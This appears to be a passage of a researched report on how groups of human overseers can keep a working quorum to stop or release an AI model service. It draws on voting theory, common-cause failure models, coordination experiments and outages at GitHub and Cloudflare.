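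In one of Gifford's examples, a nearby server has two votes and two distant servers have one each. Reading requires two votes (r = 2) and writing requires three (w = 3). If each server is down 1% of the time, a reader fails to get enough votes about once in 5,000 attempts and a writer about once in 100. In another example, three servers have one vote each, with r = 1 and w = 3. Readers fail once in a million attempts, but writers fail three times in a hundred. Giving every vote to one server is the same as having a single decider.

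Gifford's inequality also applies to the company's conflicting orders to stop and to release, whose thresholds must add up to at least six if each overseer has one vote. With the same illustrative inputs as before, and a 0.05 chance that each person wrongly calls for a shutdown, the options are:

| Votes to stop / to release | Reaching a quorum to stop | Wrongful stop | Reaching a quorum to release | Wrongful release |
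|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 5 | 0.99999 | 0.226 | 0.590 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 / 4 | 0.9995 | 0.023 | 0.919 | 0.00003 |
| 3 / 3 | 0.991 | 0.001 | 0.991 | 0.001 |

Requiring two votes to stop and four to release would let Dara and Emil halt a harmful service from their side of a broken network. It would also avoid most of the false alarms that would occur if any one person could stop the service. But about one in twelve attempted releases would have to wait for someone to become available.

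When availability is the only aim and people differ in how often they answer, the best weights are proportional to log₂(q/(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of the time a person answers. Someone who answers 90% of the time gets a weight of about 3.2, and someone who answers 99% of the time gets about 6.6. If Ana answers 99% of the time and her four colleagues each answer 90% of the time, the formula produces the same quorums as giving Ana three votes and everyone else one, with four votes needed. The smallest quorums are Ana with any one colleague, or all four colleagues without her.

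This raises the chance of reaching a quorum from 0.9958 under an equal vote to 0.9965. It also raises the chance of wrongful approval from about 0.001 to 0.009, because when Ana makes a mistake, only one more mistake is now enough for a wrongful approval. Most companies would be unwise to accept eight times as many wrongful approvals for such a small gain.

Amir and Wool prove that someone who answers less than half the time should have no vote, unless everyone else does too. If Emil's chance of answering drops to 0.4 while the others stay at 0.9, the 3-of-5 rule succeeds with probability 0.967. Giving Emil's vote to Ana raises this to 0.972.

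Past records can make people look more dependable than they are. An overseer who has answered all ten practice calls could still miss the eleventh. Amir and Wool applied their method to a system of 14 machines, using six months of measurements. Under the basic formula, a machine that never failed in that time would get infinite weight and decide alone, so they adjusted the measured rates to allow for a first failure.

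The number needed for a quorum can also change as members drop out. Jajodia and Mutchler analysed systems in which a group of computers may change a file if the group holds more than half of the up-to-date copies. The threshold shrinks as other copies fall behind, much as it does when Ana's site votes to remove Dara and Emil. They proved that one version of this method is more available than any scheme with fixed votes, if machines can fail but the links between them can't. The method helps when members disappear gradually, but not if three of five vanish at once.

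### When people fail together

All these calculations assume that overseers are absent independently of one another. Suppose instead that every call to them passes through one telephone exchange, which has a 5% chance of being down, and that each person still has a 10% chance of not answering when the exchange works. The 3-of-5 rule then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.991 = 0.942, so it fails nearly 6% of the time instead of less than 1%.

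Recruiting more people hardly helps. A 5-of-9 rule would succeed with probability 0.999 if the exchange never failed, but the risk of exchange failure lowers this to 0.949, and no number of recruits can raise it above 0.95. Adding a second, independent exchange with the same failure rate would raise the original group's chance to 0.989.

Nuclear safety engineers have standard ways to account for failures with a shared cause. In its risk assessment handbook, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the beta factor model, which treats a fraction β of each component's failures as failures of the whole group. Suppose a tenth of each overseer's absences come from something that removes all five, such as a company-wide network fault. Each person is still absent about 10% of the time, but the chance of missing a quorum rises from 0.9% to 1.6%.

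The beta factor model assumes that a failure affects either one component or all of them. A 3-of-5 quorum can still be met after losing two people but not three, so the company also needs to know how often failures remove some overseers but not all. The NRC's own plant models use the alpha factor model, which includes the share of failure events that removed exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Suppose a company reviews 100 incidents in which overseers became unreachable and finds that 92 removed one person, five removed two, two removed three and one removed everybody. Only three of the 100 incidents would have broken the quorum on their own.

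*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 405 common-cause events in US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2020. Only 69 were complete failures, and the rest were partial. The yearly number of events fell from about 33 in the first five years to about three in the last four. The paper also estimates that failures with an environmental cause, such as fire or extreme temperature, are two to three times as likely as failures in general to affect several components. These figures describe pumps, valves and generators, so a company can't apply them directly to people, but it can use the same method and record each absence with its cause and the number of people affected.

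A shared cause can also make overseers misjudge together. If there is a 1% chance that a misleading test report leads all five overseers to approve a dangerous model, the chance of wrongful approval under 3-of-5 rises from about 0.1% to 1.1%. Almost all of that risk comes from the report. Asking more people to read it won't reduce the risk, but a second test by a different team might.

### Five people available and no majority

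Barbara and Garcia-Molina studied how to assign votes to computers so that, when they lose contact with one another, some connected group can probably still act. The right assignment depends partly on the network's layout. They derived formulas for networks in which every pair of computers has a direct link, for rings, and for computers that share a single cable.

The five overseers could be placed in two ways. The first is the original arrangement, with three at one site and two at the other, which still works if the link between the sites breaks. But if each site has a 2% chance of losing all contact with its people, for example because of a power cut, the company has a 2% chance of losing contact with three people at once, which would leave it without a quorum.

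The second layout puts Ana and Ben at one site, Chen and Dara at another, and Emil at a third. Losing any one site now leaves at least three people, and the chance of losing two or more sites is about 0.12%. Brooker describes the same approach for computers. With three data centres, an engineer might use nine machines, three in each, so that a majority survives the loss of one centre and one more machine.

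The second layout has a weakness that the first lacks. If all three sites communicate through one hub and the hub fails, the group splits 2-2-1 and no site has a majority, even though all five people are available. A 5% chance of hub failure would outweigh the benefit of spreading people out. If the company instead connects the first site to the second and the second to the third, one broken link still leaves at least three people in contact. If each link fails independently 5% of the time, there is a 0.25% chance that both fail and cause the 2-2-1 split.

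Unequal votes could also prevent the deadlock. If Ana has three votes and the others have one each, Ana and Ben hold four of the seven votes and can carry on during the split. Chen, Dara and Emil would have to know that the other site now has authority, because the rule gives them no way to check.

### Working out what silence means

An overseer who has lost contact also needs to judge why, because a fallback rule may depend on the answer. Suppose a commander has a telephone line to a radar station that would be among the first targets in an attack. For illustration, assume that:

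- the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000;
- an attack has a 90% chance of silencing the line;
- on a day without an attack, an ordinary fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of silencing it.

Over ten million such days, there would be about 100 attacks, 90 of which would silence the line. Ordinary faults would silence it on about 10,000 days. So if the line goes silent, the chance that an attack caused it is 90 out of 10,090, or about 0.9%. Silence is 900 times as likely during an attack as on a normal day, but attacks are so rare that a fault is still a far more likely explanation.

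Now suppose the commander has two lines, and whatever silences one doesn't affect the other. Both would go quiet in about 81 of the 100 attacks. Ordinary faults would silence both on the same day about ten times in ten million days. When both lines are quiet, the chance of an attack is therefore 81 out of 91, or about 89%.

If the two lines run through the same relay station, a single fault there silences both. If the relay has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and an attack has the same 90% chance of knocking it out, the probability of an attack is still about 0.9%, because the second silent line adds no information. A commander who wrongly believes that the lines are independent would overestimate the danger a hundredfold. This mistake became a real possibility in 1961, when American warning lines went dead together.

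The probability of an attack after a double silence falls from 89% to about 42% if one in a hundred of each line's ordinary faults occurs in equipment that serves both lines, and to about 7% if one in ten does. To justify the 89% figure, the commander would have to be confident that almost no fault could affect both lines. A wiring diagram may not be enough evidence, since both cables could cross the same bridge without the diagram showing it.

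The estimate also depends on how likely an attack was before the line went silent. During a crisis in which the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, one silent line would imply a probability of about 47%. On an ordinary day, if an independent second line still works, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.09%, a tenth of the figure for the silent line alone. Trying another route is therefore worth the time, as is finding out beforehand which routes share equipment.

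The company's night operator has the same problem with a rule that permits a shutdown after fifteen minutes without contact. If the telephone and the messaging system both depend on the office network, two unanswered attempts are little better evidence than one that something has happened to the other overseers.

### Whether adding people adds safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials and experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could reduce security. He argued that extra people can do harm in three ways, all of which could also affect a quorum.

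Extra members can introduce a fault that disables everyone. Sagan's example is an aircraft with more than one engine. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft, which can fly on any one engine. With one engine, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 1,000. A second engine cuts it to about 1 in 48,000. A third raises it to about 1 in 33,000, because it adds another engine that could explode and barely improves the chance that at least one keeps working. In a guard force, the equivalent of the explosion is a guard who helps the attackers.

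Extra people may also lead everyone to make less effort, which Sagan calls social shirking. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes a version of his model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are 84% effective, but a third adds nothing, and six are useless. The third danger is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected by the backup.

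Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's hypotheses into a computer simulation. Administrators responded to each fall in security by hiring more guards, but their ability to supervise the guards stayed the same. Infiltrators became more common, security fell again, and the administrators hired still more guards. Shirking made this worse. Ghaffarzadegan found that overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. Because the simulation assumes these hypotheses, it can show their consequences but can't confirm that real guards behave this way.

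Critics questioned how far Sagan's argument applies. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. An extra engine can do the whole job of a failed one, but one guard may be unable to do the job of a team. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and distinguished failures that spread from one component to another from failures with a common outside cause. The distinction is useful for quorums because the remedies differ. Separate telephone lines protect against the failure of a shared exchange, but they don't stop Ana from talking her colleagues into a bad decision.

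Bunn accepted that people affect one another's performance, but showed that the result depends heavily on Sagan's numbers. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of by 15 percentage points, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% and never collapses. If the reduction is 5%, the force becomes almost perfectly effective as it grows. Adding guards can also improve individual performance, since people who expect to lose a fight may run away. A larger force has enough people to impose a two-person rule on critical tasks, and is less vulnerable to a traitor, who could be disastrous among five defenders facing three attackers but probably not among twenty.

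For the five-person company, whether 3-of-5 is safer than 2-of-2 depends on how much, if at all, members of the larger group shirk and check proposals less carefully. If each person errs 5% of the time under either rule, 3-of-5 allows less than half as many wrongful approvals. But if shirking raises the error rate in the larger group to about 6.5%, that advantage disappears. At 10%, the larger group wrongly approves more than three times as many dangerous models as two people who each still err 5% of the time.

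Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on the strength of these effects in guard forces. He proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. But guards know when such an exercise is under way, so they are less likely to shirk. To get a realistic estimate for its overseers, a company could mix unannounced, deliberately flawed proposals into their ordinary work and count how many each person approves.

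## Experiments with people who must agree with limited contact

Calculations can show how often a quorum will assemble, but not how people behave when they must agree and can barely communicate. Researchers have studied this behavior by keeping partners apart, restricting whom each group member can contact, and delaying messages between crews and their controllers.

### Hearing the same news in public or in private

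The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes an experiment in which participants played a butcher or a baker. Each could work alone or try to work with a partner for a larger profit, which they earned only if the partner made the same choice. Some pairs learned about the payoffs from a loudspeaker, so each knew that the other had heard. Other pairs got the same facts from a messenger or separately in private. More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than after either kind of private message.

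In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) examined why a public event has this effect. Participants read stories about pairs of people, such as the neighbours Edward and Sally. In one version, the two see a car crash together. In another, Sally's roommate tells her about the crash and says that Edward saw it, but Edward doesn't know that Sally knows.

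Participants rated their confidence that the characters held beliefs such as "Edward knows that Sally knows", with up to six layers. After the public crash, their confidence was about 76% for two layers and still above 72% for six. When the researchers asked whether such beliefs would be justified at any number of layers, 63% of the answers about public events were yes, as were 23% of the answers about cases like Sally's, where the correct answer was no. A second study with animated videos produced the same pattern.

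These participants were judging fictional characters and had nothing to lose, but an overseer might make a similar mistake to the 23% who were wrong. Dara may hear of an alarm indirectly, learn that Ana knows too, and assume an understanding between them that Ana doesn't share.

### Taking the risk without common knowledge

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, had people play a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they can meet in the canteen for coffee. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. The players can't communicate, and they receive a heavy penalty if one goes to the canteen and the other to the office.

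A player who arrives at 8:50 has a colleague who arrived at 8:40 or will arrive at 9:00. A colleague who arrives at 9:00 must go to the office, so the canteen is risky at 8:50. A player who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and avoids the canteen for this reason, so the canteen is risky at 8:40 too. The same argument applies to every earlier time. Two early players both know there is time for coffee, but this never becomes common knowledge. The only rule that guarantees they make the same choice is for both to go to the office every day.

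In the main experiment, 680 people recruited online played in pairs for up to ten rounds, starting with $10 each. In each round, a fully confident player lost one cent if both went to the canteen, two cents if both went to the office, and $9.21 if they split up. Going to the canteen therefore risked almost the whole stake to save a cent. If both players had always chosen the office, each would have kept $9.80. The participants kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs had any money left after ten rounds.

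The researchers also ran the game with 122 students at a Danish technical university, who did somewhat better. Across all these players, pairs in which both arrived before 8:50 met in the canteen more than 86% of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs went to different places. This didn't improve with experience. In round after round, about nine in ten players who arrived at 8:40 chose the canteen.

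Some players may have understood the danger and gone to the canteen because they expected their colleague not to understand it. But their answers after the game suggest that most didn't see the problem. Bolander and colleagues asked what arrival time would be safe if the two players could have agreed on one beforehand. Fewer than 4% correctly answered that no such time exists. In another version, 12 students used numbered cards and coloured stones, and lost everything they had won so far if they mismatched. In interviews, most still said that a low enough card made the riskier stone safe.

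People playing the electronic mail game itself in the laboratory have also departed from theory. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) tested several versions, including some based on a later theory in which players choose whether to send messages or have to pay for them. The players' behaviour generally did not support that theory.

In Rubinstein's analysis of that game, rational players hold back no matter how many messages get through. The canteen players did the opposite, so when two sites must act together, one site acting alone may be a more realistic danger than endless hesitation. If both of the company's sites must switch models at once, Ana and Dara will probably feel sure of each other after very few confirmations.

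### Who can talk to whom

A group's lines of communication also affect how well it works. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns upon Group Performance*, put 100 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into 20 groups of five. Each group sat around a table with partitions between the members. Each member had a card with five symbols, and everyone had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. They could communicate only by passing written notes through slots, and Leavitt chose which slots to open.

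He tested four layouts, with five groups in each. In the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth at the centre. In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours. The chain was a line of five, and the Y was a line with a fork at one end. Each group solved 15 problems. The figures below are averages per group:

| | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution, in seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
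| Fewest messages for a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Enjoyment of the job, out of 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

In theory, a circle can finish in three rounds of messages, and no layout of five people can finish faster. But the circle groups never settled on a procedure. The wheel groups usually had one by the fourth or fifth problem, in which everyone wrote to the person at the centre, who worked out the answer and sent it back. Solution times varied so much within each layout that Leavitt did not think he had properly tested for differences in speed, although the gap between the wheel's and the circle's fastest solutions was statistically significant.

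The wheel's average of 9.8 errors comes largely from one group. The person at its centre mistook the others' information for answers and passed it on to everyone as the solution. The group corrected this misunderstanding after a few problems, and over the last eight the wheel groups averaged 0.6 errors, compared with 7.6 in the circle. However, circle groups corrected about 61% of their errors before the problem ended, while chain groups corrected about 37%. People in the circle were also more willing to adopt a good idea. Some participants realised it was quicker to send the one symbol missing from their card than the five on it. All five members adopted this method in both circle groups where somebody thought of it, but in only one of the four wheel groups where somebody did. In another wheel group, a member who suggested it was ordered not to use it.

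In a company that used a wheel, one person, say Ana, would collect everybody's consent. This is quick and needs few messages, but Leavitt did not test the loss of a slot or a member, since he kept all of them in place and working until the end. If Ana drops out of a wheel, the other four cannot reach one another, whereas in a circle they would still form a chain and could collect three consents. A company that chooses a wheel for its speed therefore needs a second person who can take over the centre and has separate lines to everyone.

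### Unanimity among people who see only their neighbours

*Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, a 2009 paper by Kearns, Judd and colleagues, studied groups whose members preferred different outcomes, whereas Leavitt's groups had a correct answer to find. In the experiment, 36 University of Pennsylvania students played 81 games on connected computers. In each game, every student chose red or blue and could change the choice at any time, but could see only the choices of a few neighbours in the network. Everyone earned money if all 36 showed the same colour within a minute, and otherwise nobody did. Some earned more for red and others for blue, for example $1.25 for one colour and $0.75 for the other.

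The students reached unanimity in 55 games, taking about 44 seconds on average. In the other 26, they failed to agree within the one-minute limit, even though nobody was missing and everyone stood to gain from agreeing. The results show that a group can miss its deadline simply because its members have too little contact with one another, although a minute is a short time and requiring all 36 people to agree is extremely strict.

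All the networks had about the same number of links, so the differences between them came from how the links were arranged and who preferred which colour. In 54 of the games, half the students preferred red and half blue. They agreed in 14 of the 18 games where most links connected people with opposing preferences, but in only 17 of the 36 where links ran mainly within each camp or equally within and between camps. If Ana's site and Dara's tend to see proposals differently, an extra line between the sites may do more to help them agree than another line within either one.

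The students also agreed more often when one camp had more at stake than the other (22 of 27 games) than when the stakes were equal (33 of 54). They agreed least often when both camps cared strongly, in 14 of 27 games. Quorum members deadlocked over a shutdown may be in a similar position, though a real dispute can also depend on evidence that one side has and the other lacks.

### When contact spoils independent judgement

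In the other 27 games, Kearns and colleagues gave the six, nine or 14 students with the most connections a different preference from everybody else. The group reached unanimity in 24 of these games, always on this minority's colour. At first most students chose the colour they preferred, but the well-connected minority then led them to switch.

This helped everyone earn money because neither colour was wrong, but it would be a weakness in a quorum that is supposed to catch mistakes. If the other four follow Ana, the 3-of-5 rule is no safer than letting her decide alone, even though the log would show five approvals.

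Some of Leavitt's groups reached a unanimous wrong answer, though less often in the circle than in the chain. People in the circle also noticed other members' mistakes more often. In a typical message, a member pointed out that a proposed symbol couldn't be right because it wasn't on their own card. This check works because the sender has separate evidence to compare the answer with, which a colleague who receives only Ana's conclusion lacks.

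The company could keep its overseers apart until each has examined a proposal's test results and voted without seeing anyone else's vote. They could then discuss their reasons and change their votes, and the company would keep both the first and final votes on record. A long outage would also keep the overseers apart, but it might cut them off from the test results too. In an emergency, the company may not have time to record separate votes first.

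### When answers arrive late

Space missions give researchers a reason to study people who can communicate only slowly. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) gives the longest one-way delay on a Mars mission as 22 minutes, so a crew that asks for advice could wait 44 minutes for a reply.

*Communication delays impact behavior and performance aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes a test with three astronauts. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, the astronauts and their ground support teams carried out six tasks with normal communication and four with a 50-second delay. The tasks varied in how critical they were and how new they were to each astronaut. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* cites the space-station research and a 2019 study as evidence that delays of 50 seconds or more harm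 well-being, team cohesion and performance.

The study included only three astronauts and four delayed tasks, too few to show how large these effects usually are. The astronauts told Kintz and Palinkas that it covered too few tasks and too few kinds of task. Ground staff completed only 83% of their assessments, while the astronauts completed all of theirs.

Shorter delays seem to do less harm, at least in simple work. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* (Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), instructors taught beginners to stitch a wound over a remote link, with participants randomly assigned to an almost immediate connection or a four-second delay. The delayed group took longer over five stitches, although the difference had shrunk by the fifth. Instructors found the work more demanding with the delay, but the quality of the stitches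 did not differ. Although beginners can learn to pause for four seconds, an operator who needs permission to stop a harmful service may not be able to wait 44 minutes for it.

Long delays can also change who makes decisions. In Mars-500, a ground-based simulation of a Mars mission, the crew had a communication delay and more freedom to plan their own work. Karasinski's (2025) NASA review reports that people in such simulations welcomed high autonomy and rated their mood and self-direction higher. But the autonomy and the delay occurred together, so researchers couldn't separate their effects. Karasinski also lists a 2020 simulation by Fischer and Mosier in which delay had little effect on how united the crew felt with the wider mission team. That unity may instead have declined as the mission went on, especially after the midpoint.

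Mars-500 research suggested that isolated, self-reliant crews may become psychologically detached from the ground. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* warns that they may then resist mission control's recommendations. A remote member of a quorum could lose influence in the same way. If Dara's answers always come too late to be useful, her colleagues may get used to deciding first and asking her afterwards, long before any link breaks completely.

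Crews in these studies mostly needed information and advice from the ground rather than votes. A crew that hears nothing can carry on with its best plan, but a quorum that is one consent short has to stop unless a fallback rule applies. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a research review, also found few studies of delays as short as those to the Moon, or of how crews solve problems under the longest Mars delays.

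### Leaders who expect to lose their links

People who know they may lose contact can change the rules before it happens. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, observed this in a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. About 16% of the players said they had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The first scenario began with an uprising that the neighbour had stirred up in a border region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

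The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably launch a cyberattack that would stop them from firing nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time, and that nobody knew how to fix the weakness. Others learned that they could do this to the enemy. A third group had both the cyberattack and the weakness, and a fourth had neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. All of those teams had the cyber weapon. This did not match the common fear that leaders who expect to lose control of their weapons will fire them first. Among teams that had only the weakness, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some players doubted that their own weapons would work.

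However, many teams with the weakness tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders in advance or handing it to automatic systems. Schneider and colleagues don't report how many teams did this. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command links, and planned to inform the enemy of this. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

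These teams expected delegation to deter the enemy from cutting the links, since cutting them would no longer prevent retaliation. But under the first team's order, a commander has to recognise an attack on the command links, and an ordinary fault can produce the same silence. In the earlier illustration, one silent line on an ordinary day meant less than a 1% chance of an attack. Even in a crisis where the daily chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000, a silent line meant only about a 47% chance that one had occurred. A commander who took every silence for an attack could start a nuclear war over a broken cable. The players did not face this consequence, because the game had no live opponent and the researchers did not play out what followed from each plan.

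The weakness in the game was also deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues note that an attack this effective is unlikely unless a country has built a highly centralised command system with very few backups. They recommend relying less on central hubs and adding more routes between commanders, which would also weaken the case for delegating authority.

No team lost contact during the game. The players sat together or met online and discussed each decision. In at least one team this discussion restrained the leader, who reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Colleagues could not restrain a commander in this way if the commander already had authority to launch and couldn't reach anyone.

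## Databases and human key-holders that lost their quorum

The players in the war game expected to lose contact but never did. Groups of computers that decide by vote lose contact often, and their engineers sometimes publish detailed accounts of what went wrong. The holders of the internet's root key, the trustees of an online election and the members of US government boards have also lost their quorums.

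### How partitions harm computers that vote

A database often keeps the same records on several machines, which elect one machine as leader. The leader accepts every change and copies it to the others. If the others lose contact with the leader, they elect a new one. Alquraan and colleagues studied 25 systems, 15 of which choose leaders by majority vote so that they can survive a partition, a network fault that cuts some machines off from others. Partitions still caused failures in all 15.

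Network partitions are common. Alquraan and colleagues cite reports of one nearly every four days in a network that spans California, and of 40 in two years at Google caused by failures of one type of switch. Repairs take from tens of minutes to hours.

Of the study's 136 failures, 88 came from public bug reports, 16 from the published results of a testing project called Jepsen, and 32 from a tool the researchers built to break network links on purpose. They left out low-priority reports and any failure that a crashed machine could also have caused. The sample therefore shows how partitions cause damage, but not how often they are harmless.

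According to the paper's text, 80% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning they crashed the system or broke one of its guarantees. The paper's system-by-system list gives 104 of 136, or 76%. Nine in ten failures gave the user no warning, and about a fifth left damage that lasted after the network recovered. Yuan and colleagues had earlier examined 198 failures of all kinds in five of the same systems and classed only 24% as catastrophic, even though they used a broader definition.

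About 40% of the failures involved electing a leader, and the most common flaw was having two leaders at once. Typically, a fault cuts the leader off from the majority, which elects a replacement, while the old leader keeps acting as leader until it detects that it has lost its followers. In three databases, the isolated leader could no longer change records but still answered queries from its outdated copy. Dara's site would do the same if it answered from its old record of approved models.

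Overlapping quorums protect a group only if the shared member keeps a record of the first vote, and the database RethinkDB broke this condition. Suppose five servers, A to E, hold the same records. A fault stops A and B from reaching D and E, but C can still reach everyone. An administrator tells D to reduce the group to two servers, and D removes A, B and C. The standard voting method would have C keep its log of the group's decisions, but RethinkDB made a removed server delete it. C then has no record of its removal and keeps answering A and B as a member. A, B and C are a majority of the old five, D and E are a majority of the new two, and both groups can act on the same records. A company could make the same mistake if it wiped Chen's files when he left the group and Ana, unaware that he had left, then asked him for his vote.

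### GitHub's 43 seconds

According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), work to replace faulty optical equipment on the evening of 21 October 2018 cut the link between the software-hosting company's US East Coast network hub and its main data centre there. The link came back after 43 seconds, but the service took 24 hours and 11 minutes to recover fully.

GitHub ran copies of a program called Orchestrator in several places, and the copies voted on which databases accepted changes. During the break, the copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach each other, so they formed a quorum and began moving control of the databases to the West Coast. When the link returned, GitHub's applications immediately started sending changes there.

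By then the East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast. Each coast held records the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back. The number of stranded changes was small, with 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases.

Engineers saw the first alerts within two minutes and took about eight more to find that many databases were in an unexpected state. By the time they were planning a repair, the West Coast databases had taken in more than half an hour of new data. They decided to preserve the data on both coasts, even though this would make the site unusable for many people. They paused some services, restored several terabytes from backups, and waited for the databases on the two coasts to synchronize. Control returned to the East Coast after about 12 hours. GitHub then had a backlog of more than five million notifications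 to other companies' software, and about 200,000 expired before it could send them.

Eight hours into the incident, GitHub wrongly told users to expect recovery in two hours, because it assumed that the databases would keep catching up at a steady rate. The rate slowed, partly because users in Europe and then America started work and added new changes.

The vote followed the rules and never produced two winners. The quorum determined who would lead next, but it did not provide the West Coast with the writes the old leader had accepted in its last few seconds. The rules also allowed control to move across the country, although applications on the East Coast could not cope with the longer delay. GitHub later reconfigured Orchestrator to stop moving control between regions. Waiting a full minute before replacing the leader would probably have avoided the whole incident, but it would also have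 added a minute to the interruption whenever a data centre really failed.

### Partial partitions and Cloudflare's half-working switch

GitHub's main data centre lost its link completely, but in a partial partition some machines can still reach both sides, so the machines disagree about which of them are working. Partial partitions caused 29% of the failures that Alquraan and colleagues examined. In a follow-up, three of those researchers and another colleague examined 51 such failures in 12 systems (Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues, *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*). About three-quarters were catastrophic and 84% were silent. All 51 could occur after a fault separated a single machine from some of the others. The two samples probably overlap, since both draw on public bug reports for many of the same systems, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

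One failure occurred in MongoDB, a database that can run on two main machines and an arbiter that votes to break ties. If the leader, machine A, loses contact with machine B while the arbiter can still reach both, B treats A as failed and starts an election. B is the only candidate, so the arbiter votes for it and signals A to step down. A can't reach the new leader, so it starts another election and wins. Leadership alternates between them until someone repairs the network, and the database refuses requests during each election.

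In another failure, the machines in a messaging system lost contact with their leader, but an outside monitor could still reach it. The monitor therefore did not replace the leader, and the other machines stopped work and waited. Ana's colleagues could get stuck in the same way if only she could approve a change of chair and her telephone line to head office still worked.

Existing systems often respond to a partial partition by pausing some of their machines or shutting down entirely. Alfatafta and colleagues built a program that instead sends messages through a machine that can reach both sides, which kept six systems working with little loss of speed. People can do this without special software. Chen could relay votes between Ana and Dara, though both would depend on Chen to report the votes accurately.

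*Partial Network Partitioning* (Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues, 2022) attributes outages at Google, Amazon, Lyft and Cloudflare to partial partitions. *A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook) describes the outage at Cloudflare, which helps deliver and protect other companies' websites. On 2 November 2020 a network switch in one of Cloudflare's data centres began dropping some of the messages it received. Other equipment still treated the switch as working, so traffic did not move to the backup.

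Cloudflare kept essential shared information on a group of three machines. A fault stopped machine 1 from reaching machine 3, the leader, but machine 2 could reach both. Machine 1 repeatedly called elections and voted for itself, while machine 2 repeatedly voted for machine 3. The group could not accept changes during an election, so it became read-only. Machines 2 and 3, a majority, were healthy and in contact throughout, so a count of available machines would have shown a working quorum even though machine 1 kept interrupting it.

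The switch recovered by itself after six minutes. By then, an automatic system had replaced the main databases of two groups that had been unable to report that those databases were healthy. Because of a software defect, each replacement forced Cloudflare to rebuild all the backup copies. One database handled logins and relied on its copies to share the work, so its replacement was overloaded for hours. At the worst points, only 75% of automated requests to Cloudflare's control system succeeded, and its customer dashboard was as much as 80 times slower than normal. The incident lasted six hours and 33 minutes, although Cloudflare's worldwide delivery network kept working.

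Engineers diverted some of the load to copies in a second data centre. This helped the automated requests but made the dashboard worse, because users' login sessions couldn't move to the second data centre. Cloudflare later changed the settings of its automatic system because it decided that it might not want a replacement to happen so quickly for at least one database.

The title of Lianza and Snook's account refers to a Byzantine fault, in which members of a group may send conflicting or false information. Other engineers pointed out that messages had only gone missing, which is an omission fault, and Lianza and Snook added a postscript saying so. Protecting against false information from one machine would have required a fourth machine, whereas Cloudflare just needed a way to stop a machine with a bad connection from repeatedly restarting the vote.

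Both companies wrote their own accounts, and both outages attracted attention because they caused so much disruption compared with the faults that started them. The two outages can't show how much disruption a typical partition causes, but they do show why the length of a break is a poor guide to the length of the recovery. If the five overseers lose contact for a minute and both sites act in that time, the overseers may spend the next day finding out what was done at the other site and deciding which actions to keep.

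### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the system's answers, and the chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA staff. Four times a year, a group meets in a secure building in Virginia or California and uses the root key to produce three months of signatures.

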